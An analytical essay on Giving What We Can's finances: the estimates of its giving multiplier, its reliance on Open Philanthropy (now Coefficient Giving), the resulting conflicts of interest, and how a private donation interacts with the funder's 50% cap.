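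The later evaluations don't show the marginal return either. Between 2020–22 and 2023–24, annual spending rose and annual value fell, which would make the return on the extra money negative. Between 2023–24 and 2025, annual spending rose by roughly $0.3 million and annual value by $4 million, a return of about 12 to 1. Neither result is a credible estimate of the marginal return, because pledges also depend on how the wider movement is doing, and work done in one year may bring in pledgers later.

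The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies causes and advises donors, estimates in *GWWC's giving multiplier* that each extra dollar spent on promoting pledges in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities. CEARCH projected donations from past trends and a three-year average, and it checked members' answers about their giving against outside evidence. It assumed that pledgers' average giving would stay nearly level over the life of the pledge, which GWWC's later data contradict. The estimate also depends heavily on the discount rate. One reader found that a rate of about 10% cut an updated version from 14x to 8x. CEARCH was only moderately confident that GWWC raised more than it cost.

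GWWC now aims for at least 5x on marginal activities, such as pledge booths at conferences. In the discussion of *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Grilo argued that GWWC should keep expanding until the last dollar it spent brought in only about one more dollar. Whitfield (2026) replied that the margin was needed partly because GWWC counts every charity as either effective or not, and values all the effective ones equally. A donor who values some of them less will see a lower multiplier. By Grilo's figures, about 42% of pledge donations went to effective work on global health and wellbeing, which is a little over half of the pledge donations GWWC counts as effective. For someone who valued only that work, a 6x multiplier would therefore be roughly 3x. This is a good reason to stop expanding while the multiplier is still well above 1x, but it doesn't show that 5x is the right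 threshold.

Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* sets a target of 6x for the average multiplier. To reach it on a planned budget of about $4.2 million, GWWC would have to cause about $25 million of donations, $9 million more than in 2025. Each additional dollar of spending would need to bring in almost $5. A shortfall in 2026 would be some evidence that the marginal return is weaker, but it could also occur for a year or two because people are slow to respond to new outreach.

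These estimates can't simply be ranked by size. CEARCH's 13x is a forecast of how extra spending would affect pledges, measured in donations to GiveWell's top charities. For its 7x, GWWC divided a year's results by all its costs and counted a much wider set of charities. Grilo, whose 8x to 9x covers an earlier period, credited GWWC with a pledge's future gifts as soon as someone signed. Open Philanthropy used its own deductions to estimate an average return of about 6x across its whole portfolio of effective giving grants, which covers many fundraisers. The match with GWWC's 6x for 2023–24 therefore doesn't show that GWWC is a typical grantee. To decide whether GWWC or another fundraiser should get its next grant, Open Philanthropy would need marginal estimates for both, made with the same method.

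## Who pays now, and what reliance on one funder means

In early 2025 about half of Giving What We Can's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and none came from any other foundation. Individuals presumably supplied nearly all the rest. Open Philanthropy's programme usually provides at most half of an established fundraising group's funding.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) spent about $2.3 million in 2025, when it grew from 10 to 16 core staff, and budgeted about $4.2 million for 2026. In February 2026 it still had to raise about 60% of that, including about 30% from new donors. If both percentages refer to the whole budget, GWWC was about $2.5 million short and hoped new donors would supply half of the gap. The $1.7 million it no longer had to raise would cover nearly five months of planned spending.

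Some of the missing money may have been a renewal from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. Neither organisation seems to have announced a grant to GWWC since the $2.2 million of November 2024. If that grant paid for half of GWWC's costs in 2025, about $1 million was left for 2026, and GWWC would have needed roughly $1 million more for the funder to cover half of that year's costs too.

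The accounts of Giving What We Can's two charities, one British and one American, don't settle who pays for what, because both handle donations meant for other charities as well as money for their own costs. According to the Charity Commission's *GIVING WHAT WE CAN UK*, the British charity (number 1207964) received £8.78 million in 2024, spent £644,000 and kept £8.14 million. It had one employee, and £404,000 of its spending was grants to other organisations, leaving £240,000 for everything else. Most of the £8.14 million is therefore probably donors' money on its way to other charities, not a reserve for GWWC's own costs. The American charity also passes on large sums. Kindora, a compiler of American tax filings, lists a $2.1 million grant to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

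### Tips at the checkout

GWWC charges no fees on its donation platform but invites donors to add a voluntary tip. In its 2026 strategy, it describes tips as a source of sustainable funding as the platform grows, without giving an amount. Tips of 10% on $21 million of gifts would cover half of the 2026 budget. GWWC hopes to make more than $100 million a year in grants through the platform by the end of 2028. Even at that volume, donors would have to add a 10% tip to about a fifth of the money to cover the same amount.

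Tips grow with donations, and no single person can withdraw them all. But a pledger who gives directly to a charity and only reports the gift to GWWC leaves no tip, so this income depends on how many people use the platform rather than how many keep their pledge.

### Influence over GWWC's advice

Giving What We Can's *Transparency* argues that foundation money brings expert scrutiny of GWWC's work, lets the platform stay free of fees, and lets staff spend their time advising donors instead of fundraising. The point about experts is a good one. Moore (2026), who works for GWWC, notes that apart from Founders Pledge no impact-focused evaluator covers meta charities, which support other charities instead of doing direct work. An individual can hardly check a multiplier, but a grantmaker can ask for the data behind it. The point about staff time is less convincing, because GWWC still had $2.5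 million to raise in February. GWWC also acknowledges that having only a few key funders is risky, and it wants more.

One risk is that reliance on a single funder could compromise GWWC's advice. GWWC refuses money from the evaluators whose recommendations it uses, but its largest funder also funds many of them, as GWWC discloses in its list of conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge* (2023) records a grant to Founders Pledge of $2.25 million over two years from the programme that now funds GWWC, made in the same month as GWWC's own $2.36 million grant. Open Philanthropy also gave GiveWell $1.73 million for general support and, in 2023, gave Animal Charity Evaluators $350,000.

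GWWC's researchers assess evaluators and decide which to follow. A harsh verdict on an evaluator could embarrass the funder that pays half of GWWC's costs, and the researchers would know this without being told. There is little sign that this has changed their conclusions. GWWC describes Founders Pledge, which shares its funder, as an evaluator it has used before and may use again, so the shared funding did not guarantee that GWWC would follow it. GWWC also publishes its research and states the conflicts of interest in each evaluation, so outsiders can check the reasoning, but they can't tell whether researchers avoided an awkward subject.

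Some of the conflicts of interest are personal and unrelated to Open Philanthropy. GWWC discloses that its chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers, used to work at Founders Pledge and helps manage one of its funds, which donors can support through GWWC's platform.

The programme's way of scoring its grantees seems more likely to influence GWWC than direct pressure. Basnak and Snowden count a gift to one of GiveWell's top charities at full value and discount other gifts according to where they go. A fundraiser can therefore improve its score by steering donors towards GiveWell's choices, even if nobody at the programme asks it to. GWWC also offers donors options in animal welfare, climate change and AI safety, so it has an incentive to favour global health over these. Coefficient Giving has reduced this incentive a little by welcoming proposals from groups that raise money for farm animals or to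 reduce global catastrophic risks.

The conflict could get worse, because Coefficient Giving now wants to direct other people's money too. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. If GWWC ever relied on Coefficient Giving's recommendations in advising its own donors, GWWC's rule about evaluators' money would require it to turn down Coefficient Giving's grants.

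GiveWell has a stricter limit, under which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures can cover at most 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The same limit would cap GWWC's 2026 grant at $840,000, and other donors would have to give about $3.4 million instead of $2.1 million. But GiveWell is still not very independent of its funder. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. Relying on a funder for less of the budget makes it easier to survive losing that funder, but the funder can still have influence in other ways.

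### Whether "longtermist funder" is accurate

Some people worry specifically about influence from a funder whose main concern is the long-run future. That is a poor description of Coefficient Giving. By Moore's rough estimate, about 50% of its 2025 money went to reducing global catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animal welfare. Catastrophic risk was the largest area, which gives the description some basis, but global health and animal welfare together received almost as much. Some people also fund work to prevent a pandemic or an AI disaster because either could kill people alive today, rather than for the sake of the far future.

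The label fits GWWC's own grants even less well. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant came from its work on catastrophic risks, but the Effective Giving and Careers programme belongs to its global health and wellbeing side. Open Philanthropy launched it as a counterpart to the programme that builds the field of catastrophic risk reduction. A scoring system based on GiveWell's top charities also pushes grantees towards global health, whereas a critic of longtermism would fear a push away from it.

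Coefficient Giving has since promised far more to global health. Its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations total $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. Its spending on catastrophic risks may also be rising, so the new split between global health and catastrophic risks is unknown.

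Even so, both sides get most of their money from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. If the couple changed their priorities, the programme's place in the organisation would not protect its budget.

### If the grants stopped

Basnak and Snowden expected most of the programme's grantees to shrink or close without its support. GWWC would probably shrink. If Coefficient Giving withdrew and other donors gave their half of the 2026 budget, GWWC would have $2.1 million, slightly less than it spent in 2025. It could not grow as planned but could continue much of its current work. If those donors gave only half of what GWWC spent in 2025, it would have about $1.15 million and probably could not keep employing 16 people.

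Other funders might replace part of the loss, though past experience isn't very encouraging. When GWWC was short of money in late 2023, Meta Charity Funders offered it $200,000 of the $1.5 million it had asked for.

A withdrawal soon looks unlikely. Coefficient Giving announced in *Going Bigger* (2026) that the programme has nearly three times as much money available in 2026 as in earlier years. It plans to give its best grantees multi-year support and extra grants for experiments, and believes that even its most mature grantees can use more money well. Moore puts the increase at about $10 million to $30 million a year. Groups that raise money for effective charities usually receive about $7 million of the programme's budget, and it is unclear how much of the increase they will get. The announcement came in March, a month after GWWC gave its figures, so the extra money may have helped to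 fill GWWC's gap since then.

Funding after 2026 is harder to predict, because part of the increase is unspent money from earlier years and one-off additions to the budget. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls Coefficient Giving's extra giving to global health and wellbeing "a temporary surge", meant partly to prepare for billions of dollars it expects from new donors. Programme staff also warn existing grantees that any top-up they win through the call for proposals will be given only once and will not raise later renewals. A group that uses such money to hire permanent staff will need other donors a year or two later. If the new donors arrive late or prefer other causes, many fundraisers will be looking for replacements at the same time.

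One for the World, which asks students and young professionals to give 1% of their income, has already lost Open Philanthropy's support. In late 2025 it had enough money for about five months and faced a deficit of $160,000 for the year to June 2026. Its director said that its results had improved modestly but other groups' had improved more, and that a new competitive round had compared it with all of them at once. A grantee can therefore lose its funding even if its work hasn't got worse. One for the World responded by appealing to individuals, who may be easier to persuade when the gap is $160,000 than when it is $2 million.

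### Whether a private gift adds money

A $1,000 donation to GWWC could add $2,000, $1,000 or nothing to its funds, depending on how Coefficient Giving sets its grant.

The effect of a private gift on GWWC's $4.2 million budget depends partly on how Coefficient Giving applies its usual 50% cap. If it decides in advance to pay half of the planned budget, its grant is $2.1 million regardless of other gifts, and each private dollar adds exactly one dollar. If it applies the cap to what GWWC actually raises, its grant can't exceed the total of private gifts. If private donors give $1.6 million, it can give at most the same amount, and another $100,000 from them allows it to add $100,000 of its own. Once private gifts pass $2.1 million, the cap no longer matters, and a funder that only wants the budget filled will give a dollar less for every extra dollar GWWC raises elsewhere.

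| Private gifts | Total with a fixed grant of $2.1 million | Total if the grant matches gifts, then only fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | $3.7 million | $3.2 million |
| $2.1 million | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| $2.6 million | $4.7 million | $4.2 million |

In the last column, the total is twice the private gifts or $4.2 million, whichever is smaller. Each extra dollar from a donor therefore adds two dollars to the total until private gifts reach $2.1 million, and nothing after that.

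In February 2026, a private dollar probably still added at least a dollar to GWWC's budget. GWWC wanted about $1.3 million from new donors alone, which suggests that private gifts were well below $2.1 million. The funder's share of about half in early 2025 is also consistent with a cap limiting its grant. But the cap is only a general practice, and with three times its usual money, Coefficient Giving could waive it and fill the gap itself.

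Coefficient Giving would keep any money that a gift to GWWC displaced for other grants. By its own estimate, its effective giving grants returned an average of about 5x to 6x in 2025. In early 2025, Basnak and Snowden knew of more than $10 million of promising projects that they did not expect to be able to fund. A donor who trusted their judgement would have lost little if a gift to GWWC had in effect paid for one of those projects instead, but one who wanted GWWC in particular to grow would have had reason to object. The programme's budget has since grown, which makes a freed dollar less valuable.

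GWWC says that it and Open Philanthropy both wanted Open Philanthropy to provide a smaller share of GWWC's budget. That share can fall because private gifts add to the budget or because they replace grant money, so donors can't tell from the aim alone whether their gifts would displace Open Philanthropy's funding.

A reader of Giving What We Can's 2023 appeal proposed a three-year funding formula that would show donors how their gifts affect the funder's grant. Suppose Coefficient Giving promised 50 cents for every private dollar. GWWC could then meet a $4.2 million budget with $2.8 million in private gifts and a $1.4 million grant. The funder's share would fall to a third, and every donor would know that a $1,000 gift brought in another $500.

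Under the proposal, GWWC would lose private gifts and part of its grant together in a bad year, just when it most needed a steady funder. The author did not discuss this drawback, but did want limits on how far the grant could move, and a guaranteed minimum would soften the loss. Staff would also have a stronger reason to spend time raising money for GWWC itself, which would undo one of the advantages GWWC sees in foundation money. Neither organisation seems to have adopted such a formula. Until one does, a large donor can at least ask GWWC before giving whether Coefficient Giving has already fixed its grant for the year.
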